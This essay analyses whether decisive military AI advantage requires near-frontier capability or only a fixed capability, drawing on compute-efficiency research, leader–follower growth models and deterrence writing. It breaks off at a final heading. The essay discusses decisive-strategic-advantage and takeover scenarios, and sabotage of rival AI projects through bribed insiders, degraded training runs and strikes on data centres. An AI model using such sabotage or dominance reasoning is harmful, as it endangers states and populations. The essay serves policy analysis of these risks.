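# Relative and absolute thresholds for militarily decisive AI capability

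## What the two thresholds mean

Strategists disagree about how capable an actor's AI must be before it changes who can win a war. An actor is any state, company, faction or other group that can build or obtain an AI system and decide on its use. Some strategists think the threshold is relative, meaning that an actor's AI must be close to the frontier, the highest AI capability that any actor has at a given time. Others think the threshold is absolute, meaning that certain capabilities, such as designing certain weapons or running swarms of autonomous drones, give decisive power to any actor that reaches them, however far ahead the leader may be by then.

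The disagreement matters because the cost of training an AI model to any given standard has been falling steeply for more than a decade. Training means running large amounts of data through specialised chips until the model does its task well. If the cost falls by another factor of ten, people who set the threshold at different levels will disagree about whether more actors become militarily decisive. So will people who agree on the level but mean different things by "decisive".

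### Where to put the bar

C_i is the capability of actor i, and C_max is the capability at the frontier. An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability, C*. Actor i meets it when C_i ≥ C*, whatever other actors achieve. A relative threshold is a fixed fraction, θ, of frontier capability. Actor i meets it when C_i ≥ θ × C_max, so the capability required rises as the frontier rises.

Suppose θ is 0.9 and the leader scores 90 on some scale. The relative threshold is then 81, and a rival scoring 85 meets it. When the leader reaches 100, the threshold rises to 90 and the same rival no longer meets it, although its own system is as good as before. The rival would have met an absolute threshold of 80 in both cases.

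The fraction is only a convenience, because nobody has a scale of military AI capability on which 90 is meaningfully nine tenths of 100, and a different choice of units would change which actors meet the threshold. A maximum lag behind the frontier, L, is more reliable because it only requires people to agree on which of two systems is better. Under this version, actor i meets the relative threshold at time t if C_i(t) ≥ C_max(t − L), that is, if it can already do whatever the leader could do L months ago.

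*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) states the relative view directly: "Advantage is necessarily relative." It argues that if superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, improved a country's forces only gradually, other states could build their own and keep rough parity. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise holds that the size of the lead is what matters, and denies that there is any level of capability at which a one-week lead over China would give the United States supremacy. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on proliferation, states the absolute view. It argues that AI can help people design cheap and very lethal weapons and that the price of that AI will keep falling, so the means of mass destruction will spread unless governments act first.

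How many actors can reach an absolute threshold depends on how high it is. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) consider both extremes. If the important thresholds require far more resources than anyone has yet invested, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them. If the barriers are very low, small groups might develop military capabilities that destabilise everyone else.

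### How one efficiency gain has two effects

The clearest account of what cheaper training does comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*; Pilz and colleagues published it again in 2025 in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, one of the main academic meetings on AI. They treat a model's performance p as a function of the money i that its developer spends on compute, meaning the chip time for training: p = f(i). (The letter i is now an investment in dollars and no longer the label of an actor.)

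The function has two stages. An investment i buys b = f_h(i) computing operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware, and an algorithm turns those operations into performance p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, and either improvement lets the same money yield more performance than it did a year earlier. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and that the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Combined, those two rates would make training ten times cheaper in about 22 months.

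Now apply the tenfold gain. Every dollar does the work that ten dollars did, so the new function is the old one with ten times the money in it:

f_new(i) = f_old(10 × i)

In this equation, the access effect is that a given level of performance costs a tenth as much, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys performance that used to require a budget ten times larger.

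GPT-3 is a real case of roughly this size. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for the language model in 2020. Pilz and colleagues report that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to get the same performance for a tenth of the price. An actor with $460,000 could then have trained a model as good as GPT-3. But an actor that still had $4.6 million could, if the saving carried over to bigger models, have trained one that would have cost $46 million in 2020. Both results follow from the same saving, unless the richer actor chooses not to use it to train a more capable model. So each view starts from a real effect, the absolute view from the access effect and the relative view from the performance effect.

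Pilz and colleagues took the two effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, where Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) had worked them out for data instead of money. Tucker and colleagues also make a point that supports the relative view. If everyone has the same algorithms and keeps the same data, a gain in efficiency doesn't change the rank order of actors. It can still change the gap between them, because some gains act like multiplying everyone's data and others like adding a fixed amount to it. If a leader has 1,000 units and a follower has 10, multiplying both by ten still leaves the leader with a hundred times as much. Adding 100 units to each gives the leader 1,100 and the follower 110, so the leader has only ten times as much. Releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with enough hardware can run it, is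 closer to adding a fixed amount, and it most helps the actors who had the least.

To show when different actors gain access to a capability, Pilz and colleagues imagine a "Capability X" that a model acquires once its performance passes a certain level. Three kinds of actor want it: large investors, who spend heavily to push the frontier forward; secondary actors, such as companies that train models on a moderate budget without trying to lead; and individuals or small research groups with very little to spend. At time 0, nobody can afford a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor can afford one at time 1, the secondary actor at time 2 and the individual at time 3, all without raising their budgets. By time 3, the same efficiency gains have given the two bigger spenders models that perform well above the level Capability X requires.

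Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, add a Capability Y to the scenario. Y is more dangerous than X, and the large investor already has it by the time the secondary actor reaches X. The different kinds of actor cross an absolute threshold at X one after another, while the large investor alone stays above a strict relative threshold throughout. If Y is what wins wars, the absolute threshold belongs at Y, which the secondary actor has still not reached at time 2.

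In this example, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that every actor benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that an actor can use only the models it trains itself. They later relax these assumptions. AI companies raised their investment thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, with most of the increase coming from the leading companies, and the leading developers have become reluctant to publish their methods. Both trends widen the gap. The release or theft of a model's parameters narrows it, because the recipient avoids the cost of training.

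Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean something a developer can measure directly, such as a language model's error on test data. A capability is a problem that the model can solve in the world, and it may appear abruptly while performance improves gradually. Both thresholds concern capability, so a small lead in measured performance could correspond to a large military lead or to none at all.

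The argument entered public debate in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek drew wide attention for building strong models on few chips. Heim and Huang replied that algorithms have always become more efficient over time, and that the gains that let DeepSeek catch up to a given capability would probably also let others build more powerful systems on larger clusters. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on 2,000 export-grade chips, and they were glad it had not had 200,000 of the newest ones. Heim also co-wrote the theoretical model behind this argument, so his reading of DeepSeek applies the theory to a new case but is not an independent test of it.

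### What "decisive" means

The atomic bomb shows why the word "decisive" needs care. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how AI might let one actor dominate the rest, recounts that in the late 1940s only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war while that lasted. Once the Soviet Union had bombers and then missiles of its own, the prospect of a first strike without massive retaliation dwindled. American bombs could still destroy cities, but the United States had lost any hope of defeating its main rival without intolerable losses.

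Decisive military advantage, in the strict sense, is the ability to defeat or disarm any rival, including one with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman use this sense when they say that an AI would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation to confer such an advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two tiers of advantage, and only the upper one meets this standard. The lower tier, "subnuclear dominance", would let a state subdue its adversaries, for instance by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact. The upper tier, a "strategic monopoly", would also upend the nuclear balance.

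Even here, definitions of "decisive" vary. Delaney calls an advantage decisive if its holder has a negligible chance of failing, and reserves "overwhelming" for success with negligible harm to the holder. By his definition, a decisive advantage could leave American cities at some risk. Katzke and Futerman would object to that. They observe that the United States might well win an all-out war with China today, but that the possible loss of one major city is enough to deter it from trying.

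A more modest ability is denial, which means stopping a stronger opponent from winning without being able to defeat it. Pruet and colleagues point to the war in Ukraine, where the combination of unmanned systems and digital operations has undermined old assumptions about how well large weapons platforms survive. A defender who makes an invader's ships and tanks too vulnerable to use has changed the outcome of a war but still can't conquer anyone. Many people would correctly call that ability decisive in the ordinary sense of the word.

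Other writers mean the power to inflict mass destruction, which requires neither victory nor a successful defence. Felix Choussat argued in AI Frontiers in July 2026 that existing drones are enough for attackers willing to kill indiscriminately. If he is right, this threshold is fixed and the frontier passed it some time ago. Hendrycks and colleagues treat dominance and mass killing as separate problems. They discuss dominance under competition between states, with deterrence as the remedy, and mass killing by rogue actors under terrorism, with nonproliferation as the remedy.

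The two meanings can blur when a writer considers who would be willing to use a weapon. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive only if the actor could plausibly bring itself to use it. A pathogen that killed nearly everyone except a chosen few might then be decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy with the same weapon.

Much of the apparent disagreement over thresholds comes from this difference between relative and absolute standards. Imagine a militant group whose AI matches the frontier of five years ago, and suppose that is enough to help it build a weapon that kills thousands. Delaney, who asks whether one side greatly outmatches its competitors militarily, would not count the group's AI as decisive. A tenfold fall in the price of training would not change his mind, since the leading states would have advanced too. Someone applying the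 absolute threshold in *AI and Cheap Weapons* would count it, and would expect more such groups after the next fall in price. These positions are compatible, and *AI and Cheap Weapons* contains both, because it also holds that superintelligent AI would give its owner dominance over everyone without it.

Some disagreement remains even when both sides use the strict sense. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, because everyone else has advanced since. Whether a military capability loses its value in this way depends on the task. In a zero-sum contest, where a system is only as good as its margin over the opponent's, the leader's next model can cancel a latecomer's gains. Where the task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little to the result, the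 latecomer's version works about as well as the leader's.

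## The case that only actors near the frontier count

How good a military force has to be depends on its opponent. An air defence that stops every missile the enemy owns is good enough until the enemy buys a missile it can't stop. The relative view applies this to AI. When training gets cheaper, the performance effect improves the leader's AI as well as the follower's. If the leader uses the saving to move ahead, the follower faces a stronger opponent and its chances of winning stay about the same. So even though more actors own good AI, the same few could win a major war with it.

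This argument needs support for two claims, that the side with the worse AI loses and that followers stay behind. Neither is obvious, because armies have sometimes won with worse equipment and technological leads have usually eroded.

### How much a small margin is worth

Pilz and colleagues find zero-sum contests in several civilian fields. In algorithmic trading, a firm whose software is a fraction of a second faster can take the profitable trade, and a competitor that is nearly as fast gets nothing. A lawyer's argument has to beat the other side's, however good both are. They conclude that leaders in such settings may keep dominating even if their models are only marginally better.

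They don't list war among their examples. Some parts of war do resemble high-speed trading, such as radio jamming, where one side's software tries to predict what the other side's radios will do. But two armies are almost never equal in everything except speed, as two trading firms can be. Numbers, geography and willingness to take casualties also decide wars, so a small lead in AI probably matters most between sides that are otherwise well matched.

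The leader has advantages besides a better model. Pilz and colleagues expect the large investors who reach a new capability first to have little competition, or even a monopoly, until further efficiency gains let others reach it too. Large investors also own more chips, so even where a better model would add little, they can run more copies of the model they have, and run them faster. Pilz and colleagues suggest using this extra computing power to defend against weaker actors, but it would be just as useful for attacking them.

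Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect a nation's power to depend on how many AI chips it has as well as how capable its AI is. A follower that steals the leader's best model but has a tenth of the leader's chips can run a tenth as many copies. Cheaper computing doesn't change that ratio if both sides benefit equally.

Pruet and colleagues point out that frontier models have tended to improve at many skills at once, with marked gains in mathematics, coding and writing. If that continues, the group that reaches one important threshold first will reach many others first. A leader then wouldn't have to guess which capability will matter in a war.

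### When a lead becomes decisive

A lead can be useful without being decisive in the strict sense. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage only if it improved military capability extremely fast or in a single jump, and also undermined existing deterrents, above all nuclear ones. They don't claim that either condition will hold. They borrow the idea of a decisive advantage from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, and argue that the prospect of such an advantage makes the race extremely dangerous.

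*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) counts Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, among the people who hold this view. It also collects Aschenbrenner's arguments for it. He wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". If AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply, he thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear deterrents, and to let its owner destroy a rival's military power without significant casualties.

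Amodei's claim is more modest, because lasting superiority is much less than the ability to disarm anyone. He wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and hopes they can turn it into an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand. Amadori and colleagues note that he again wrote, in a later essay on DeepSeek and export controls, that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage.

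In 1991 a US-led coalition routed Iraq's large army in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. The Gulf War is a fair example of how much a technological lead can matter in battle. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the victory was closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues call subnuclear dominance. Aschenbrenner's claim requires the higher tier, dominance over nuclear-armed states, which no war has tested.

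### Whether followers can keep up

Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap because they expect rivals to match gradual gains, for instance if AI spread through economies as Industrial Revolution technologies did. This is a serious objection to the relative view's claim that a lead wins wars, since most industrial progress has been gradual.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo drew a different lesson from the same history. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to people who expect many AI projects to advance side by side. As Kokotajlo paraphrases their argument, some rivals will always be only slightly less powerful than the leader, and coalitions will form to counterbalance it. He replies that the importance of being slightly behind depends on how fast everyone is moving.

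He later decided that one of the post's key arguments was flawed and wrote an improved version, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take over the world). It seems plausible to him that for much of history a technological lead of 30 years wasn't enough for that, but that during and after the Industrial Revolution it was. Now suppose AI makes progress s times faster than it was then. The same technological distance takes less time to cover:

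lead needed = 30 years / s

Kokotajlo considers values of s between 10 and 100, which reduce the lead needed to between 3 years and 0.3 years (under four months).

He offers this as a conjecture, and it doesn't account for followers speeding up too. Suppose the leader has 30 secret discoveries and the follower makes 10 discoveries a year, which puts the follower three years behind. If AI makes everyone's research ten times faster, the follower makes 100 discoveries a year and needs under four months to find the same 30. The leader's actual lead has then shrunk tenfold, along with the lead it needs.

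Faster progress therefore helps the leader only if it shortens the follower's delay by less than it shortens the lead needed. That could happen if the leader has the best AI doing its research and publishes little, so that its secret discoveries pile up faster. It could also happen if the follower is waiting for something physical. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. If research runs at ten times its old pace, a follower that has to wait three years for a factory falls behind by what used to be 30 years of progress.

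### A model of a leader and a follower

Sytsma built a model to find out when an early lead fades and when it reinforces itself. It has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and Sytsma assumes AI can replace any human worker. Three gaps separate the blocs: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. The leader begins 3, 6, 12 or 24 months ahead. This head start then fades, and the gaps grow or close depending on the forces between them.

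The simplest case leaves out hardware limits. Let x be the gap in the quality of AI and z the gap in its deployment, both in logarithms. Once the head start has faded, they change as follows:

dx/dt = λx · x + β · z

dz/dt = ρ · x + λz · z

When λx and λz are negative, each gap tends to close as followers copy the technology and start using it themselves. β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it widely, and ρ measures how much deployment speeds up as AI improves. The gaps close for good only if λx + λz is below zero and λx · λz is larger than β · ρ. This means that copying and adoption by followers must be stronger than the loop in which use improves AI and better AI increases use.

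Two of Sytsma's illustrative cases show the difference. In a "scaling wall", where progress in AI stalls, λx and λz are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The follower catches up because λxλz is 0.0625, which is larger than βρ at 0.005. In a "development flywheel", λx and λz are both −0.2, while β and ρ are both 0.9. The gaps grow because λxλz is 0.04, which is smaller than βρ at 0.81, even though each gap would shrink by about 18% a year on its own. The leader can therefore pull away even when its technology leaks to the follower.

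Scarce hardware can slow this loop, but it can also start another. A leader that earns more from its AI can spend more on chips and data centres, which lets it use more AI and earn even more. A follower may know how to build an equally good model and still lack the machines to run it widely. This matters for the relative view because cheaper training mainly helps a follower build the model and does much less to help it get the machines.

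Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing the unknown values at random from wide ranges. The gaps closed in 20% to 24% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and on how quickly investment responded. In 39% to 62% of runs, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's, which means it grew about 26 percentage points a year faster. The remaining runs also diverged, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer at the end. A longer head start made the extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the gaps closed.

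These shares are easy to misread as probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, where a positive value means that better AI speeds up its own improvement. Positive values make up 62.5% of that range, and in these equations any positive value makes the gap grow, since the other conditions then can't be met. Most of the runs that diverge do so because of where the range was set, and nobody knows where it should be set.

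About 1,500 runs should have had no such self-improvement, and only 82 of them, roughly one in 18, reached a hundredfold gap, almost all through reinvestment in hardware. The simulations support the claim that a lead can last without an explosion in AI capability, but give much less support to the claim that it would become overwhelming without one.

An income lead also does not translate directly into military power. In an online summary of the simulations, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma cautions that the model traces income gaps and leaves out alliances and third parties. A bloc a hundred times richer than its rival could outspend it on weapons, but a poor state with a secure nuclear arsenal can still deter a rich one.

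### What the trailing state would do

The follower could attack the leader's AI as well as trying to catch up. Whether an attack makes sense depends on how the follower expects the lead to benefit the leader. Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations, one with a lead in AI and one permanently behind. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity, and the follower can attack the leader's AI or wait.

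A simple version of the trailing state's choice uses four quantities. Let p be the chance that the leader's AI will give it a decisive advantage, D the loss that the trailing state would then suffer, q the chance that an attack would prevent this, and A the cost of the attack, including any retaliation. Attacking makes sense if

q × p × D > A

When AI improves gradually as resources grow, p is small. The trailing state would lose by attacking and can tolerate the outcome if it doesn't, so Pruet and colleagues see no strong motive for it to strike. When AI improves abruptly, a small lead could quickly become decisive. Waiting might then leave the trailing state worse off than a war would, which gives it a much stronger reason to attack first. The expectation of slow progress is itself stabilising, because a state that believes it has time to respond is less likely to attack first.

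Pruet and colleagues describe a third case, "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary capabilities in a few narrow areas. Their example is the rapid improvement of AI models in cybersecurity. They don't work out the trailing state's incentives in this case, but the same reasoning applies, and the answer depends on what the AI is good at. If the leader's AI is superb at finding flaws in ordinary commercial software, the trailing state has a serious problem but will probably survive it. If the AI is superb at finding hidden missile launchers, p × D may be as large as in the abrupt case. The trailing state also has to judge from outside which of these capabilities the leader has, and it may assume the worst.

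The skills of frontier models have risen together, which also fits poorly with the idea of spiky AI, strong in some fields and weak in others. The more that pattern holds, the less a trailing state can hope that the leader's strength will stay confined to one field.

The abrupt progress that would make a small lead decisive also gives rivals the strongest reason to destroy that lead before its owner can use it, which is a problem for the relative view. Katzke and Futerman argue against the race for superintelligence on these grounds. They say states can halt a project by coercion or force if they see early that it will bring a decisive advantage. A rival, they add, might prefer a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, with some risk of escalation, to the permanent loss of its security.

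Hendrycks and colleagues go further and call sabotage the default. They name the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A rival could begin with espionage. It could then pay or blackmail insiders to tamper with training data, or have hackers quietly degrade a training run so that the model performs poorly. If that failed, it could attack a data centre's cooling system or the power plant that supplies it and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. They argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that building one underground would take three to five times as long and still leave it open to insiders and hackers.

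Defenders of the relative view have several replies. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would give it a share of the benefits, partly to prevent last-ditch attempts at sabotage. But a state that expects to have lost by the time the offer comes has a strong reason to act earlier, while it can still change the result.

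A stronger reply is that a rival can't sabotage progress it doesn't see. Pruet and colleagues think that important advances made inside a small data centre may be essentially impossible to observe from outside, while Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would be too large to hide. Both could be right about projects of different sizes. Cheaper training makes projects easier to hide because they need fewer chips to reach a dangerous capability. But a leader that wants to stay at the frontier will still tend to build the largest and most visible data centres.

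History also gives less reason to expect sabotage than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. They recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In both cases the stronger side would have been stopping a weaker one from catching up, and neither attack happened. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction needs the weaker side to attack the stronger one, which can hit back harder. Sabotage is still plausible, especially if it is covert, but calling it the "default" is a strong claim.

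Delay weakens the saboteur's position further. Sytsma simulated a follower that acts only once the leader is five times richer. Some runs would have ended in a hundredfold gap if the follower had not acted. The toughest measures, which slowed the leader's AI progress and restricted its hardware, prevented that gap in 93% of these runs without self-improving AI but in only 12% of those with it. The measures resemble export controls more than sabotage, so the figures are only suggestive. If they carry over to sabotage, the follower would have to act while the gap is small and the evidence of danger is weakest.

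Even successful sabotage wouldn't make the trailing state militarily decisive, because wrecking a rival's data centre doesn't conquer or disarm the rival. However, this form of denial can be carried out with bribed insiders, competent hackers or missiles, none of which require AI near the frontier. A state years behind in AI could still stop the leader from exploiting its lead if its attacks got through.

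## The case that reaching a fixed capability is enough

A bridge doesn't get stronger when its owner trains a better AI model. If a drone can find the bridge and hit it today, the same drone can do so in five years, unless the owner rebuilds the bridge or puts something in the drone's way. The absolute view rests on tasks of this kind, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. Physics, biology or the target itself determines how hard some military tasks are.
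2. A system that is good enough for such a task can do it, whatever AI a rival owns.
3. The access effect keeps lowering the price of a system that good.
4. So the number of actors that can do the task keeps rising.

This argument is compatible with the performance effect. The leader's AI gets better too, but on these tasks the improvement doesn't take the ability away from anyone else. Someone who rejects the conclusion has to show that few important tasks stay fixed, or that AI is only a small part of what they cost.

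### Cheap AI and cheap weapons

Felix Choussat applies the argument to weapons of mass destruction. In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, the first of a series of essays, he expects AI to help people make existing kinds and design new ones.

He worries most about weapons that mainly require expertise, because AI can supply it. He accepts that nuclear weapons are different, since a group with free technical advice would still have to pay for enrichment and large-scale manufacturing. A biological weapon needs far less equipment, and software for attacking computers needs almost none. His main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had plenty of money, and he blames its failures with biological weapons on a poor understanding of what it was working with.

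An AI can be useful for making weapons even if nobody built it for that purpose. Medical researchers may want a model that understands dangerous viruses, and a company may want one that finds flaws in its own software. Choussat points out that the skills that make these models valuable are often the same ones a weapons designer needs. Once someone steals, sells or publishes such a model, anyone with a copy gets those skills too.

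Choussat compares AI with cryptography to explain why the price will fall. In 1943 the US Navy paid $50,000, about $1 million today, for each Bombe, a machine for breaking German ciphers. Governments could control who did serious work on codes while it required machines like that. Academic researchers published RSA, a powerful encryption method, in the late 1970s, but ordinary people didn't own computers fast enough to run it until the early 1990s. Government control then collapsed. Choussat thinks this ended well because encryption mostly protects people. He expects AI that can design weapons to spread in much the same way, with much worse results.

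Choussat also estimates when this could happen. He starts from a 2023 estimate by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that an AI could match human scientific reasoning after training with about 10^35 computing operations, roughly ten billion times as many as GPT-4 used. Choussat expects a leading company to be able to afford this training by the early 2030s, and the price to fall to single-digit millions of dollars by the end of that decade.

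These numbers are inconsistent. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, according to Pilz and colleagues, so ten billion times as much training would cost about $10^18 at the same rate. Choussat assumes that better chips can eventually cut the cost by a factor of about 250 and better algorithms by about 10,000, or 2.5 million combined, which still leaves about $400 billion. The cost would fall to $4 million only if training needed 100,000 times fewer operations than he assumes. That is possible, since he calls 10^35 an upper bound and notes that human scientists learn from far less data than AI does. But the forecast then depends on how much less training is enough, which nobody knows. Prices may well keep falling, as he says, but his dates deserve little weight.

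Choussat agrees that whoever has the most computing power will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. This gives governments a period in which few actors can afford a new capability. Secrecy and export controls can lengthen that period, but he doesn't think they can extend it indefinitely, because other researchers will find the same ideas and other countries will learn to make their own chips.

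### Good enough to win the exchange

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) make a similar argument about war between states. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the mirage is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. American policy has often relied on this belief. For instance, an executive order by President Biden singled out models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

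Gupta and Reddie think strategists should look instead at exchange ratios, meaning what each side pays to destroy the other's equipment. The United States has put much of its money into aircraft carriers, advanced fighters and other expensive platforms. An adversary that can reliably destroy them with cheap drones doesn't have to match American spending on chips or frontier models. It needs only "sufficient" capability to exploit the weaknesses of those platforms. The AI that matters most for this recognises targets, combines sensor data and assesses damage, and it can be quite small.

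People who argue that a fixed capability is enough cite the small models that Ukraine runs on modest hardware in the field. They also cite Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training software to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. The dataset shows that somebody has worked on the problem, but not that software trained on it would succeed against a real destroyer in a war.

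A simple calculation shows how far "sufficient" can be from "best". If a drone costs c and destroys its target with probability p, then on average

cost of destroying one target = c / p

Suppose the drone costs $2,000 and the target is a vehicle worth $5 million. With primitive software that succeeds 10% of the time, destroying a vehicle costs the attacker an average of $20,000 in drones. With software that succeeds 80% of the time, it costs $2,500, and with a frontier system that succeeds 99% of the time, it costs $2,020. The first improvement saves $17,500 per vehicle, while the second saves only $480. No future model can save more than another $20, because the success rate can't exceed 100%. An attacker with the 80% system therefore already gets nearly all the savings that the leader gets.

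But p depends on the defender as well as on the software. If the defender finds a cheap way to hide the vehicle, p might fall back to 10%, and the attacker's system would no longer be good enough. Whether a capability is sufficient therefore depends on the opponent's defences, even when it doesn't depend on the opponent's AI.

Another gap in the argument is that a small model can still be the best at its task. A model with a few million parameters could be the best in the world at spotting destroyers, which would put its owner at the frontier for that task. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did. Cases like these show that computing power is a poor measure of threat, which is Gupta and Reddie's main claim, though they don't say it is irrelevant. The absolute view needs the further claim that an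 actor can do serious harm with a model well behind the best one for the same task.

### When better stops mattering

That further claim is that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which by the early 2000s got more than 99% of digits right on a standard test. Leading companies have multiplied their computing power many times since then, but they have gained almost nothing on this task because so little room for improvement remained. Meanwhile, the price of matching them has kept falling, and a student with a laptop can now train a digit reader that does about as well.

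A ceiling on capability turns a relative threshold into an absolute one. The relative threshold, θ × C_max, rises only when the frontier, C_max, rises. If nobody can exceed a ceiling K on some task, the threshold stops rising at θ × K. In the earlier example, the leader's rise to 100 moved the threshold to 90, which excluded a rival with a score of 85. If 100 is the ceiling, the rival needs only five more points to reach the threshold, and no later model from the leader can raise it further.

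Some ceilings are technical: a model may have learned everything about a task that its data and design allow, so that more training no longer reduces its errors. Pilz and colleagues cite researchers who found such a ceiling only in a simplified experiment and thought most applications were still far from one. Other ceilings are practical. For example, a voice-controlled device with a fixed set of commands gains nothing from better recognition of rare words. Practical ceilings are probably more common in war, where a bomb that lands close enough to destroy a building doesn't need to land any closer.

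However, soldiers try to fool the software that looks for them, which people don't do when they write digits for software to read. One of Pilz and colleagues' own examples has the same problem. They suggest that a fairly weak language model may already catch most harmful phrases in a content filter, so a better one would add little. That is true only until people learn which phrases the filter catches and start using others. Against an opponent who adapts, a model's accuracy can fall from 99% to 60%, and the side with the better model may recover faster.

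A ceiling lasts only as long as the target stays the same. Power stations and human bodies change slowly, but radio signals and camouflage can change between one attack and the next, so the relative view fits contests over them much better.

### If anyone could build a bomb

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most general form of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Real nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have such weapons. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

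In his story the secret gets out sooner or later, and no government can confiscate all the world's metal and glass. Some people destroy cities out of hatred or for extortion, and some just to see what happens. One of their bombs, made of glass and metal, would destroy Chicago however many warheads the United States had, even if American scientists had since invented something better.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from secretly breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve problems that require global cooperation. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered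 greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Its value here is in showing why the number of holders matters so much on the absolute view. Suppose each of N holders independently has a probability q of using the weapon in a given year. The chance that at least one of them uses it is

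1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is one in a million, this probability is about 1 in 110,000 with nine holders and 63% with a million. On the relative view, most of those million holders wouldn't count, because they are far from the frontier.

### Whether leaders can defend with better AI

The leader can keep improving its defenses while others catch up. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the companies with the best models could use them to find and fix software flaws before anyone with a weaker model can exploit them, or to detect disinformation automatically. If leaders could do this for every kind of attack, the absolute view would be wrong, because the fixed capability would no longer work by the time another actor reached it.

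Let L be the follower's lag and D the time the leader needs to develop and deploy a defence, both counted from the day the leader discovers the dangerous capability. The defence is ready in time if D is shorter than L. If D is 30 months and L is 12 months, everyone is exposed for 18 months. Bostrom similarly describes vulnerabilities as periods that begin when mass destruction becomes easy and end when protection becomes affordable, if it ever does.

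Frontier AI can shorten the research, but research is only part of D. A hospital still has to install the software update, and a factory still has to make the vaccine. In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Choussat leaves open whether attackers or defenders will win when both have powerful AI for cyber operations. He is more confident that attackers will do well against old systems that run essential services and rarely get updates. The leader's model may find a way to repair such a system, but that doesn't help if the operator can't interrupt the service to install the repair.

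Some attacks may have no defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker model. The defender's task is harder because the attacker needs only a substance that harms people, while the defender needs a treatment that works against that substance, doesn't harm the patient and arrives in time.

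Pilz and colleagues add that ceilings make the balance between attack and defence more important. If the leader's model is no better than the attacker's at the relevant task, the leader can rely only on having more chips. Those may be enough to scan a great deal of software, but they would help much less against a disease that nobody can treat.

### A design is not a weapon

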